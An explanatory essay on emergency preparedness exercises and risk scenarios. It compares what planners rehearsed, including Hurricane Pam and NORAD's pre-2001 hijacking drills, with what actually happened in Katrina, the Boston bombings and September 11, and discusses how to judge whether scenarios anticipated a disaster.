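# Preparedness exercises and the catastrophes that followed: what scenarios anticipated, what they missed, and how to judge whether a set is complete

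## Scenarios, exercises and stress tests

Governments, regulators and companies prepare for disasters by writing down a possible course of events, such as an influenza pandemic, a flood at a power station or a collapse in house prices, and checking whether their staff, plans, buildings or balance sheets would cope. But the disaster that occurs may differ from the one they imagined. Several of the worst disasters since 2001 struck organisations that had rehearsed or calculated something similar. People still disagree about how similar those scenarios were to the actual events, and whether anyone could have noticed in advance what was missing.

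A scenario is a description of a course of events, from cause to harm, that an organisation uses to make or test a plan. An organisation's scenario set is all the scenarios it plans or tests against. *NHS emergency preparedness, resilience and response exercise programme 2024 to 2030*, a timetable for England's National Health Service, contains a small set. It assigns one exercise theme to each of the seven years from October 2024, including mass casualties and hazardous materials, so a hospital that follows it practises each theme once in seven years.

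### Tabletop, command post, field and calculation

An exercise is a rehearsal in which people respond to a scenario, and the cheapest kind is the tabletop exercise. A facilitator describes an emergency to the people who would manage it and gives them a series of problems, and they discuss what they would do. The exercise takes hours rather than days and doesn't require sending out ambulances. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA, 2020) wants facilitators to remind players that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment", which presumably makes it easier for them to admit that they don't know what the plan says.

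In a command-post exercise, managers use the same rooms, telephones and screens as they would in a real emergency. A control team sends them scripted messages in real time, and the crews and vehicles they direct are usually simulated. FEMA's nearest equivalent is the "functional exercise". Exercise Cygnus, Britain's 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, was a command-post exercise, according to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report*.

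In a field exercise, which British planners call live play and FEMA calls a full-scale exercise, people and equipment actually move. Actors with painted wounds arrive at an emergency department, or staff evacuate a building. Field exercises cost the most and happen least often. NHS England's *NHS Emergency Preparedness Resilience and Response Framework* (2022) requires a tabletop exercise every twelve months but a command-post exercise and a live one only every three years. It also requires an unannounced test every six months, alternating between day and night, of whether the organisation can reach its key staff. A real emergency can count as the command-post or live exercise if the organisation records the lessons and writes an action plan.

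A stress test of a bank or nuclear plant needs no players. Analysts calculate whether the bank or plant would survive a prescribed severe scenario. A bank supervisor, for example, might prescribe a deep recession in which house prices fall by a third. The bank estimates how many borrowers would default, subtracts the losses from its capital and compares what remains with a required minimum. The result depends on the bank's model of its borrowers as well as on the scenario. British emergency planners use the same term differently. In *Exercising Best Practice*, a set of templates from the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the UK government, a "stress test" is a tabletop exercise in which the facilitator deliberately challenges the players' assumptions, and it involves no calculation.

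### Three questions about risk

All these methods begin with something that might go wrong, but a full account of risk needs more than that. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed what became the standard account, in which a question about risk is really three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen.

An answer to all three is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. Risk, in their definition, is the whole set of such triplets:

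*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

For example, a hypothetical hospital has 400 beds, two diesel generators in the basement and fuel for thirty hours. Its emergency planner considers three kinds of power cut and assumes at most one cut a year to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Scenario (*s*) | Probability in a year (*p*) | Patients whose treatment stops (*x*) | Probability of at least this much harm |
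|---|---|---|---|
| Mains off for under an hour | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2225 |
| Mains off for a day, generators run throughout | 0.02 | 50 | 0.0225 |
| Mains off for three days, fuel runs out | 0.0025 | 400 | 0.0025 |

The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom row upward. Kaplan and Garrick call the plot of this column against the harm the risk curve. They disliked the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, and the table shows why. The product is exactly 1 in every row, so the formula rates a brief interruption the same as the loss of power to the entire hospital, although the two call for quite different preparations.

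Each row also stands for a category of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick's own example is "pipe break", which covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. "Mains off for a day" likewise covers a mild Sunday and a freezing Monday with every operating theatre in use. An exercise can play out only one of these, so somebody has to choose which one will represent the rest. The table also includes only the scenarios its compiler thought of. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, marked the set with a small "c" for "complete", meaning that it should hold all the possible scenarios or at least the important ones.

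A figure like 0.0025 corresponds to one event in 400 years, and no hospital has records long enough to measure that. Kaplan and Garrick addressed this problem by separating frequency, which repeated trials can measure, from probability, which expresses a state of knowledge. They used a lottery to define a scale for probability. Someone about to draw from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 has a certain confidence of drawing 632 or lower, and "probability 0.632" means that degree of confidence. On this view, probability is meant for situations where data are scarce. The planner can consult the grid operator's records and the experience of other hospitals, and state how sure she is.

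### What a prescribed scenario leaves open

Suppose a regional authority instructs the hospital to prepare for a day without mains electricity. The instruction specifies what happens, but gives no probability for it. It may also specify the consequences, or leave the hospital to work them out by exercise or calculation. Kaplan and Garrick called a set of scenarios and their consequences, written as pairs (*sᵢ*, *xᵢ*) without probabilities, a *hazard*. It becomes a risk only when someone adds the likelihood of each pair.

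Whoever chose the scenario probably had some view of its likelihood, but holding the exercise does not make that view more precise. British officials plan against a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning a challenging but plausible version of a risk, and "plausible" covers a wide range of probabilities. A hospital that copes well with a rehearsed day without mains power has learned something about *x* in the middle row of its table. It has learned nothing about how often the mains fail, and very little about the bottom row, where the fuel runs out. The exercise therefore supplies only part of the information the finance director needs to decide whether a second fuel tank is worth the money.

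How much the missing probability matters depends on what the exercise is for. UK government guidance on business continuity (keeping an organisation running through a disruption) gives three main purposes: validating arrangements and finding improvements to them, training staff, and testing whether plans and systems work. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience has a longer list that includes exploring issues, identifying gaps and demonstrating capability. These aims can conflict. An organisation that wants to demonstrate its capability has a reason to pick a scenario it can handle, while one looking for gaps should pick a scenario it may well fail. The Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) favours looking for gaps, and warns that an exercise which shows a perfect plan was probably a wasted chance to exercise something else.

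Discovering a threat that nobody had thought of is harder than any of these, because the players are given the threat. In FEMA's procedure, the planning team takes the type of threat from the organisation's existing risk assessment. Players may then learn a lot about how they fail under a listed threat, but they will rarely come across an unlisted one. Formats that let someone invent freely offer the best chance. FEMA's games leave room for "what if" questions, and the Cabinet Office describes a technique called "Playing Red", in which one team acts as an opponent and resists the main group's strategy. An opponent who wants to win may find a line of attack that the plan's writers overlooked.

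For training, the likelihood of the scenario hardly matters. FEMA and the Cabinet Office both tell planners to set the objectives first and then write a scenario that serves them. In the Cabinet Office's example, an exercise to prepare for an aircraft accident at a particular airport has to get the details of that airport right, but if the aim is to practise crisis procedures in general, planners may change the details as long as the players still find the scenario credible.

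Military planners have gone much further than changing details. *Exercise Planners* (Schilter-Lowe, 2004), an article from the public affairs office of the North American air-defence command NORAD and its partner US Northern Command, describes an exercise held that year with more than sixty agencies. The scenarios included releases of sarin, mustard gas and chlorine, a "dirty bomb", several hijackings, explosions in tunnels and on bridges, and the derailment of a train carrying chemicals. They produced about 10,000 simulated deaths. The director of training, Colonel Gene Pino, explained that the planners deliberately let attacks succeed so that responders could practise dealing with the aftermath. One lesson was that people in protective suits need relieving sooner when the temperature is 94 degrees Fahrenheit. That lesson applies to any chemical spill on a hot day, even if the scenario that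 revealed it was unlikely. Reading such a script as the commands' forecast of imminent terrorist attacks would be a mistake.

### A hospital rehearses a power cut

The emergency planner at the invented hospital decides to exercise the middle row of her table, a day without mains power. She has taken her hazards from the local risk register, which lists "power failure" and "flooding" as separate, unrelated entries. Preparation can already go wrong here, because a storm that brings down the power lines may also flood the basement, where both generators stand. Relying on the register, she plans every later step as if the generators will work. The thirty-hour fuel tank reflects an earlier decision of the same kind. Years ago somebody chose how long a power cut the building should be able to get through, much as nuclear engineers choose a "design basis", the set of events that a plant must withstand.

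The planner then sets the objectives, which FEMA says should be specific and measurable. FEMA's example is a city that must issue a public alert within fifteen minutes of learning of a chemical spill. The planner writes two objectives: staff will have every ventilated patient on a protected supply within ten minutes, and the generators will have fuel for the full day. The objectives also determine what the evaluators will watch, and because neither mentions the lifts, no evaluator is assigned to them.

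In March a dozen managers meet for a tabletop exercise. The facilitator announces that the mains failed at two in the morning. The head of estates replies that the generators will start within fifteen seconds, and since nobody in the room can show otherwise, the discussion moves on. The managers do discover that the fuel supplier named in the plan stopped trading the year before. Tabletop exercises are good for finding errors like this in documents and in people's understanding of who does what, but poor for finding faults in machinery, because they rely entirely on what the players believe about it.

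The live exercise follows in October, when engineers cut the mains supply to one wing. The generators start, but the lifts in that wing stop working because they are not on the emergency circuit, so porters cannot bring patients down from intensive care on the fourth floor. Even this test makes the hospital look somewhat better prepared than it is, because everyone knew the date and the day shift was on duty, with three times as many porters as at night.

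The evaluators now write an after-action report, which British planners call a post-exercise report. FEMA's version describes how the participants performed against each objective, sorts the observations into strengths and areas for improvement, and comes with an improvement plan that lists corrective actions. To write it, the evaluators compare what happened with the plan and look for the reason behind each difference. They can easily skimp on this search and record only that the lifts failed. The lifts failed because the electrical drawings predate the wing, which means that other equipment there may be on the wrong circuit too. At a follow-up meeting, managers agree on the findings and give each corrective action an owner and a deadline.

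The wording of those actions matters, because a manager can satisfy a recommendation to "review" or "consider" something by holding a meeting. All three sample recommendations in the Cabinet Office's model report are worded this way. FEMA asks for measurable actions with dates, though its own worked example is a seminar to clear up confusion about roles. At the hospital, such an action would read "Estates will move the lifts in the new wing to the emergency circuit by 31 March and test them under load that week."

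Somebody then has to do the work, but the budget may be spent on something else, or the only engineer who understood the problem may leave. FEMA tells organisations to track every action until it is complete and to check afterwards that it worked. NHS England requires the exercise log to record what has changed as a result, and describes the log as key evidence for any inquiry.

Suppose the hospital does all of this. The estates department moves the lifts to the emergency circuit and signs a contract with a new fuel supplier, and the next live exercise, this time at night, goes well. The change to the lifts will help staff in many emergencies that the planner never wrote down, as long as the generators run. But both generators are still in the basement, which could flood, and the fuel contract won't help if neither generator stays dry.

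## What counts as anticipating a disaster

Suppose that a winter storm floods the basement of the invented hospital and both generators stop. The chief executive can tell an inquiry that the hospital anticipated this, since its risk register lists both "flooding" and "power failure" and its staff have rehearsed a power cut three times. A patient's family can reply that nobody anticipated it, because every rehearsal assumed that the generators would run. Both are right, because "anticipated" can stand for at least five different claims:

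1. Somebody *mentioned* the event somewhere, in a register, a research paper or a newspaper.
2. An organisation *adopted* it as a scenario and planned or tested against it.
3. The scenario *matched* the event in the features that mattered for the response.
4. An exercise *exposed* the gap that later did harm.
5. Somebody *closed* that gap in time.

A single document can prove that somebody mentioned a hazard, but proving that somebody closed a gap takes evidence of work done, such as a signed contract or a generator on a higher floor. After a disaster, people often cite a mention as if it proved that the gap was closed. A stronger claim can also be true when a weaker one is not. The hospital's exercise exposed a fault in the lifts that would also matter in a flood, although the scenario contained no flood.

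### Choosing the features to compare

A scenario can differ from an event in cause, place, scale, speed, duration, the number of things that go wrong at once, and the systems that stop working. One way to judge how well the two match is to change one feature at a time and ask whether any responder would then have to do something different. This is better than counting the features they share, because some features don't affect anyone's work.

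At the hospital, a nurse with a ventilated patient does the same things whether a storm or a faulty substation cut the mains, so the cause doesn't matter to her work. Duration matters mainly when the cut outlasts the backup fuel. The same plan works for five hours or twenty, but not for thirty-one. A simultaneous flood changes nearly everything. For the engineer who has to restore the mains, the cause matters most. Whether a scenario matches a disaster therefore depends on the job, and the same scenario can prepare ambulance crews well but engineers badly.

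### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004 about 300 officials met in Baton Rouge to plan for an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, that would flood New Orleans. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. A Senate committee investigated the response, and its chapter *Hurricane Pam* shows that emergency managers had talked for years about "the New Orleans scenario" and that Louisiana first asked FEMA to pay for a plan in August 2000. FEMA also adopted the scenario for its own planning. According to the House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative*, the agency chose 25 catastrophes to plan for and began with this one.

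Judging how well the scenario matched Katrina takes longer. Many of the comparisons come from *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Beriwal, 2006), a statement to the Senate by the president of IEM, the contractor that ran the exercise. The storm, flood and death figures for Katrina below come from the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina* (Knabb, Rhome and Brown), whose death toll was revised in 2023.

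| | Projected for Pam | Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | Slow Category 3, passing west of the city | Faster Category 3, passing east of the city |
| Rain | 20 inches | 8 to 10 inches across southeastern Louisiana |
| Flooding in New Orleans | 10 to 20 feet | About 80% of the city, up to about 20 feet |
| Levees | Overtopped | Overtopped and breached |
| Evacuated before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
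| In public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| Deaths | 61,290 | 1,392, in all states |

Beriwal's table lists 18 inches of rain for Katrina, which would be a closer match to the scenario, but Knabb and colleagues found no more than 12 inches in Louisiana. The difference hardly matters to a boat crew, because they face deep water either way.

The difference between an overtopped levee and a breached one matters more. Water stops flowing over a levee when the storm surge falls, but it keeps flowing through a breach until someone plugs the hole or the water levels even out. Rescuers could use much the same plan for both, but engineers needed a different one for breaches because they had to find and reach them, and the local levee boards had no warning system to help. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the investigation, said at the hearing that the state had left breaches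 out of the exercise after FEMA cut the budget (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, 2006).

The projected deaths were about forty-four times the actual number. Evacuation explains part of the difference. If 80 to 90 per cent of people leave instead of 36 per cent, the number who stay falls to between a third and a sixth of what the planners assumed, and the projection falls from 61,290 deaths to roughly 10,000 to 19,000, which is still far too many. Pam's planners projected that about 1.2 million people would stay in the region and one in twenty of them would die. *Loss of life caused by the flooding of New Orleans* (2009) put mortality among people exposed to the actual flood at about one in a hundred, similar to earlier floods. The projection was therefore probably several times too high even apart from its evacuation estimate.

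Beriwal argued that the frightening projection must have influenced officials as Katrina approached, though she gave forecasters and the media most of the credit for the evacuation. State transport officials also told House investigators that Pam had greatly improved their contraflow plan, which opens a motorway's inbound lanes to outbound traffic. But they had drawn on earlier hurricanes as well, and nobody has separated the two influences.

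### What Pam exposed and what it left open

Many of the people who stayed had no car. FEMA had published an estimate in 2002 that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area lacked transport. Yet when FEMA judged the proposed exercise too expensive in April 2004, the planners cut six topics from it, including evacuation before landfall. They reasoned that existing studies and plans already covered that evacuation, while hardly anyone had planned for the aftermath.

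That was a sensible way to spend a small budget, but it meant that nobody rehearsed the decision to evacuate the city. The officials who would have to make that decision did not take part either. Mark Wallace, who helped design Pam, told Senate investigators that the governor, the mayor and the head of FEMA could have reached binding agreements if they had participated. In 2005 the governor and the mayor ordered a mandatory evacuation only 19 hours before landfall, although the House Select Committee judged that they had adequate warning at 56 hours.

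The planning did expose the gap in moving people after landfall. At a follow-up workshop in July 2005, participants estimated that they had done less than a tenth of the transport planning. The head of the city's emergency office said New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The group's timeline called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in position 50 hours before landfall. One FEMA official thought they would need 5,000 buses a day. No level of government arranged either number, and IEM delivered the draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before the storm.

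Participants in the Pam exercise devised a "lily-pad" method of rescue, in which boats and helicopters drop people on the nearest high ground and a second group collects them. During Katrina the first half worked, and crews saved thousands of people. But many of them then waited for days on dry ground without food or water, because no vehicles came.

Small delays had used up the time available to finish the work. A workshop planned for September 2004 was postponed because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel, although it eventually committed more than $1.5 million to the project. The officials also disagreed about whose job it was to finish the work, which probably helps explain why nobody hired the buses. Walter Maestri, the emergency director of Jefferson Parish, regarded the Pam documents as commitments by FEMA. He expected its trucks within two or three days, but said that substantial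 relief took eleven. Scott Wells of FEMA replied, in effect, that the state had promised to write detailed plans in six areas and had made progress in only one, medical evacuation. Beriwal called the plan a "bridging document" that state and local officials were supposed to turn into operational plans.

Pam revealed less about communications. Communications was on the original agenda, but a plan for displaced schoolchildren took precedence, and the planners postponed it to a later workshop that never happened. Jesse St. Amant, who ran emergency preparedness in Plaquemines Parish, told the Senate that nobody had expected to lose every means of communication. When satellite phones finally arrived, they did not work.

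Whether officials anticipated Katrina therefore depends on which part of the disaster is meant. They had identified the gap in transport after landfall but had not closed it, while communications was only a topic on their list. The Select Committee called Katrina primarily "a failure of initiative", which seems fair for the buses but less so for communications, because the planners had not yet worked out what would fail.

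### The credit given to preparation in Boston

On 15 April 2013 two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 250. Responders took 118 of the injured to nine hospitals in 18 minutes, according to *UNIFIED*, a study of emergency departments after a later attack. Many people have credited the low death toll to preparation.

Some of the credit given to exercises comes from people with an interest in the answer. The state's emergency management agency and other organisations involved in the response wrote the official *After Action Report for the Response to the 2013 Boston Marathon Bombings* (2014). In a passage quoted by the trade site EMS1, they credited "safety planning exercises and the robust medical support at the marathon" with helping to minimise casualties. A review by the US Department of Homeland Security found that participants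 credited the department's own grants, training and exercises. Their interest doesn't make the claim false, and people who were there know things that outsiders don't. But they can't easily know how the day would have gone without the exercises.

The official report pairs exercises with medical support, but their effects are hard to separate. Doctors and nurses were at the finish line because runners collapse there every year, and they might have saved many of the same people even if the city had never rehearsed a bombing. A Harvard study, *Why was Boston Strong?*, set out to examine both prior preparation and action in the moment. In the passages reproduced in Firestorm's *Why Was Boston Strong?*, the researchers attributed a few of the successes to luck and others to planning that would be hard to copy outside Boston, but judged that most were deliberate and that other cities could reproduce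 them. This is better evidence than a funder's review, though it still rests on judgement about a single day.

More persuasive evidence would come from tracing a particular practice from the exercise to the event. Pam is a good example. Its participants designed temporary medical staging areas, where staff would examine rescued people before sending them on, and proposed three university sites. During Katrina, officials opened two of the three, and the New Orleans airport served as another staging area. This shows that the planning changed what people did. To show that it also saved lives, someone would have to estimate how patients would have fared without the staging areas, perhaps by comparing them with similar patients elsewhere.

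Such comparisons are hard because mass-casualty attacks differ so much and few leave usable records. *Education and training as a key enabler of successful patient care*, a review of lessons from terrorist attacks, could draw recommendations from the literature on only 6.24 per cent of them. Several of those recommendations came from Boston. It is reasonable to believe that exercises helped there, but nobody can yet say how many lives they saved.

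### Right in kind but wrong in scale

Pam's planners foresaw that hospitals would fill with patients while their generators ran out of fuel. They expected the storm to affect 15 per cent of hospitals across thirteen parishes. Two weeks after Katrina, only three of the 29 medical facilities in the two central parishes, Orleans and Jefferson, were fully working.

The scenario was right about what would go wrong, but its hospital evacuation problem did not match the one in the actual disaster. If a few hospitals fail, ambulances can take the patients to neighbouring hospitals, but if nearly all of them fail, rescuers have to move the patients out of the region, past flooded roads, with aircraft and boats that other rescuers also want. The exercise had found no solution for patients trapped by rising water.

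A scenario can still match a disaster when its numbers are far off. The planners expected 12.5 million tons of debris and Louisiana got about 22 million, which mostly meant using more trucks for longer. An error of scale matters when it passes a point where more of the same response is no longer enough, such as the thirtieth hour of the hospital's fuel supply. Planners can look for such points in advance, even if they don't know how large the next disaster will be.

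### Wrong in cause but still useful

In 2007 a student shot dozens of people at Virginia Tech. *Pre-hospital management of mass casualty civilian shootings*, a review of the medical literature, reports that the low mortality rate among patients treated by responders was credited to the training and joint planning that had followed the attacks of September 2001. A lone student is very different from a team of hijackers, but after either attack ambulance crews have to sort the wounded and get the most serious cases to surgery. The marathon's medical staff, who had prepared for exhausted runners, are a similar case.

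Here the exercise deserves credit for preparing responders but not for predicting the event. Responders can fix a weakness that would have mattered in a later event even if no one mentioned that event. For the police and anyone trying to prevent the next attack, the comparison also has to include the cause. Even medical crews benefit only to the extent that the work is the same. Practice with gunshot wounds won't teach a hospital how to decontaminate sarin victims. FEMA's regional director claimed in *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) that Pam's plans would also help in other emergencies, which was probably true of the plans for shelters but not of those for draining a city.

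### Can any scenario match any event?

A sceptic can object that some scenario will match whatever happens if the description is loose enough. "A storm overwhelms a southern city" fits Katrina, but so do many other sentences that nobody would call foresight.

One way to judge whether a scenario anticipated a disaster is to ask what an organisation would have done if it had prepared fully for the scenario as written. The Hurricane Pam scenario had 200,000 to 300,000 people needing evacuation after landfall, so an official could work out how many buses to hire and where to send them. An official could not do that from "a storm overwhelms a southern city". A looser description matches more events, but the match is weaker evidence of anticipation because the description gives people less to act on.

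Critics can make the opposite mistake and demand too much detail. The planners expected the Leeville Bridge, west of New Orleans, to collapse. Katrina instead broke the Twin Span bridge to the east. A dispatcher would have to send trucks another way, but anyone who had planned for losing a major bridge would have had alternative routes ready.

Whoever judges the match still has to choose which jobs count, and may be tempted in hindsight to choose the ones that fit. A list written before the event partly guards against this. For Pam, the topics put off to later workshops included security, command and control, feeding and communications, so a fair comparison has to include them even though the exercise did not reach them. A match can still happen by chance, and every scenario an organisation writes makes that more likely.

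## Failure of imagination: hijacked aircraft before September 2001

At nine o'clock on the morning of 11 September 2001, staff of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, were due to practise evacuating their headquarters near Washington. In the scenario, a small corporate jet developed a mechanical fault and hit one of the building's towers. By nine, a hijacked airliner had hit the World Trade Center in New York, and before ten another hit the Pentagon, 24 miles from the headquarters. A spokesman told UPI (2002) that it was "just a strange coincidence". There is no reason to doubt him, because the scenario contained no hijackers and the staff only had to leave the building.

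Other people in the US government had come much closer to imagining the attacks, in which nineteen members of al-Qaeda, the Islamist network led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field after the passengers fought back. Almost three thousand people died. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, lists four kinds of failure: imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Despite the term "failure of imagination", the commissioners found that several people had thought of using aircraft as weapons, but that no agency had worked out what followed from the idea.

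### The Commission's argument

The idea of using a hijacked aircraft as a weapon had been around for years before September 2001. Algerians who hijacked an airliner in 1994 may have meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 a man involved in a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine authorities that he had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 intelligence agencies received a report, which they could not corroborate, that some Libyans wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center. In March 2000 a lawyer at the Justice Department wrote 34 pages on the law of shooting down a hijacked aircraft. The 9/11 Commission's *Notes* record his view that a fuelled Boeing 747 could destroy virtually any building in the world. These hints are more striking listed together than they were at the time, scattered among many thousands of other warnings.

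Since one person's idea doesn't protect anybody, the Commission wanted agencies to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". They already had one. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, intelligence officers spent decades developing methods for avoiding surprise, which the commissioners reduced to four steps:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
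2. Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.
4. Adopt defences that would deflect the attack, or at least give earlier warning of it.

The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not analysed, from the attackers' point of view, how to use an aircraft as a weapon. The 9/11 Commission believed that if it had, its analysts would soon have noticed that the attackers needed someone who was willing to die and could fly a large jet. That would have suggested signs to watch for, such as suspected extremists taking flying lessons or trying to buy flight simulators. The Center defined no such signs, so nobody asked for reports of them.

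In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorist interest in aircraft training in Arizona, and in August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The director of the CIA received a briefing on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but this had no effect on the agencies' warnings. No one reviewed how vulnerable airliners and air defences were to suicidal hijackers. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the methods for avoiding surprise "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried".

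There is good evidence that agencies skipped these steps, but it is harder to know what would have happened if they had taken them. The commissioners already knew how the plot had worked when they wrote that analysts would soon have spotted the need for a pilot. An analyst in 1999 might have spotted it too, but then noted that no terrorist group had ever had a suicide pilot who could fly a large jet and concluded that the attack was too difficult to worry about.

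The Commission also found that analysts had applied the methods in one important case, al-Qaeda's efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. So the agencies still knew how to do this work, but they were doing it on other scenarios.

### A Learjet from Atlanta

Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, had worried about air attacks since the 1996 Atlanta Olympics. He told the Commission that this worry came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence warnings. In 1998 he chaired a tabletop exercise intended to show that Washington was inadequately protected. In his scenario, terrorists seized a Learjet on the ground in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards a target in the capital. Clarke asked officials from the Pentagon, the Secret Service and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) what they could do about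 it.

Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia. But the pilots would need the president's permission to shoot, and there was no mechanism for getting it. The exercise ended without a clear answer.

Clarke's exercise therefore exposed a gap that nobody closed, much as the Hurricane Pam planners exposed the shortage of buses. But closing it would probably not have changed the outcome in 2001, because no fighter got close enough to a hijacked airliner for its pilot to need permission. The more serious problem that morning was finding the aircraft. Clarke's tabletop exercise was unlikely to reveal that problem because he had told the players where the Learjet was and what the people on board intended.

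In August 1999 a paper by the FAA's intelligence office set out a few main ways in which bin Laden's followers might hijack an airliner, including a suicide hijacking. The analysts judged a suicide hijacking unlikely because it offered no "opportunity for dialogue". They assumed that the hijackers would want to bargain for the release of Omar Abdel Rahman, a cleric in an American prison, and other captives. They had some reason to think so, since the president's daily intelligence briefing had reported such a plan the previous December. For hijackers who want to trade hostages for prisoners, killing everyone on board is a last resort. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the analysts had the right scenario in their set but gave it too low a probability, because they were wrong about what the attackers wanted.

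The FAA repeated this judgement in the spring of 2001, in a CD-ROM presentation for airlines and airports. According to *The First 109 Minutes*, an Air Force history of the attacks (Jones 2011), it went to the authorities at Logan, Newark and Dulles, the airports from which the hijacked flights later left. In it, the FAA mentioned suicide hijackings but added that "fortunately" there was no sign of any group considering them. The FAA also made a better guess, that a hijacker planning a spectacular suicide would probably choose a domestic flight, whereas the military's exercise planners were assuming that hijacked flights would be international.

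### What NORAD rehearsed

In April 2004, while the Commission was holding hearings, President George W. Bush said that nobody in government "could envision flying airplanes into buildings on such a massive scale". USA Today then reported that NORAD, the North American air-defence command, had held drills in the two years before the attacks in which hijackers used airliners as weapons, and that one of the imagined targets was the World Trade Center. The newspaper also described a drill in which fighters staged a mock shoot-down over the Atlantic of a jet supposedly carrying chemical poisons. The Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Bush Administration's Misstatement of the Day* (2004) reprints the article.

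The Commission's staff had interviewed two of the people who planned NORAD's exercises, Paul Goddard and Ken Merchant, the month before. The Commission reported that planners assumed the aircraft would come from outside the United States, which left time to identify it and send up fighters. USA Today also reported that the aircraft in the exercises came from abroad. General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, had said the same less than a month after the attacks, when he described a drill in which a plane from a foreign airport hit a well-known American target (Associated Press, *NORAD Trained for Hijacking Event Before Terrorist Attacks*, 2001).

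The accounts also conflict on whether the exercises used real aircraft. USA Today wrote of exercises "using real aircraft", and NORAD confirmed that various civilian and military planes had played the part of hijacked ones. Miles Kara, who investigated the air defence for the Commission, wrote in *9-11: Training, Exercises, and War Games* (2009) that NORAD's exercises generally included a hijacking, but only on paper. Both could be right, since NORAD was describing regional drills and Kara may have meant its larger command-post exercises, but neither account identifies the exercises precisely enough to be sure.

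The sources conflict more sharply over whether NORAD rehearsed shooting down hijacked aircraft. The Mail & Guardian's *'Unrealistic' war game pooh-poohed before 9/11* (2004) quotes a NORAD statement that it had rehearsed hijackings "but never with the intent of lethal engagement". The mock shoot-down over the Atlantic contradicts this, unless NORAD did not count the jet full of poison as a hijacking.

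Kara later reviewed audio recordings from NORAD's Northeast sector, which was responsible for the airspace where all four hijackings took place. The recordings cover Vigilant Guardian, a large annual exercise under way from early September 2001. In *9-11: Exercise Vigilant Guardian 01; a summation*, Kara reports that the sector practised no relevant hijacking before the morning of the attacks. The exercise included asylum seekers who hijacked a Cuban airliner and asked to go to New York, but another sector dealt with them. In another scenario, terrorists threatened to blow up an airliner over New York, but its pilot didn't know they were on board. The sector also rehearsed an order to fire on a rogue American fighter pilot, and withdrew it when he reported that he was over a populated area.

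These recordings are better evidence than what officials remembered in 2004, when most of them had reputations to protect. But they cover only about nine days, so they can't show whether a drill in 1999 or 2000 had the World Trade Center as its target. Kara also helped write the Commission's account of the air defence, so his review is not an independent check on that account.

USA Today mentioned one exception to the rule that simulated hijackings began abroad, an exercise with flights from Utah and Washington State that NORAD had planned by July 2001 but held later. This was evidently Amalgam Virgo 02. Gilmore (2002), in *NORAD-Sponsored Exercise Prepares For Worst-Case Scenarios*, reported that about 1,500 people took part in June 2002, and that a Delta airliner and a Navy transport played the hijacked planes. The previous year's Amalgam Virgo had involved a cruise missile launched from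 a barge. The 2002 scenario shows that, before September 2001, NORAD's planners could imagine a hijacking that began inside the country. But the hijacked planes in the exercise flew to airfields in Alaska and British Columbia, and nobody had practised even that scenario by September 2001.

### The scenario that Positive Force left out

In the spring of 2001, planners for the Joint Chiefs of Staff were preparing an exercise called Positive Force 01. NORAD officers proposed an event in which terrorists hijacked an airliner and flew it into the Pentagon, but the planners rejected the proposal.

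The story came out three years later, when the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, released an email that Terry Ropes had written a week after the attacks. The Mail & Guardian reported that Ropes, an officer who had been on temporary assignment to NORAD, told colleagues that Pacific Command feared the event would distract from its objectives for the exercise, and that joint staff officers found it "too unrealistic". The Commission gave the same two reasons, and added that the exercise was mainly about a war in Korea and that the imagined airliner was coming from overseas.

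The group's director accused the Joint Chiefs of having stopped NORAD from preparing for "a very likely, and very deadly terrorist strike" (Brian, in *POGO letter to Hon. Thomas K. Kean*). "Very likely" is hindsight, and the accusation also misjudges the exercise's purpose. A Defense Department spokesman said in CBS News' *Military Mulled Terror Plane Drill* that the exercise was meant to help military leaders cope if the Pentagon's operations centres were out of action. The players would have practised commanding forces from elsewhere, so a large fire would have served as well as an airliner in the scenario.

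The Commission described the proposal's aim more broadly, as a test of command arrangements and NORAD's readiness. Air defenders might therefore have learned something too, but they would have been practising against another aircraft from abroad.

It was reasonable to reject the proposal as a distraction, since planners should choose scenarios that serve the exercise's objectives. The scenario's improbability was a weaker reason, because an exercise in working without the Pentagon needs only a cause that its players will accept, however unlikely.

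### How the scenarios differed from the attacks

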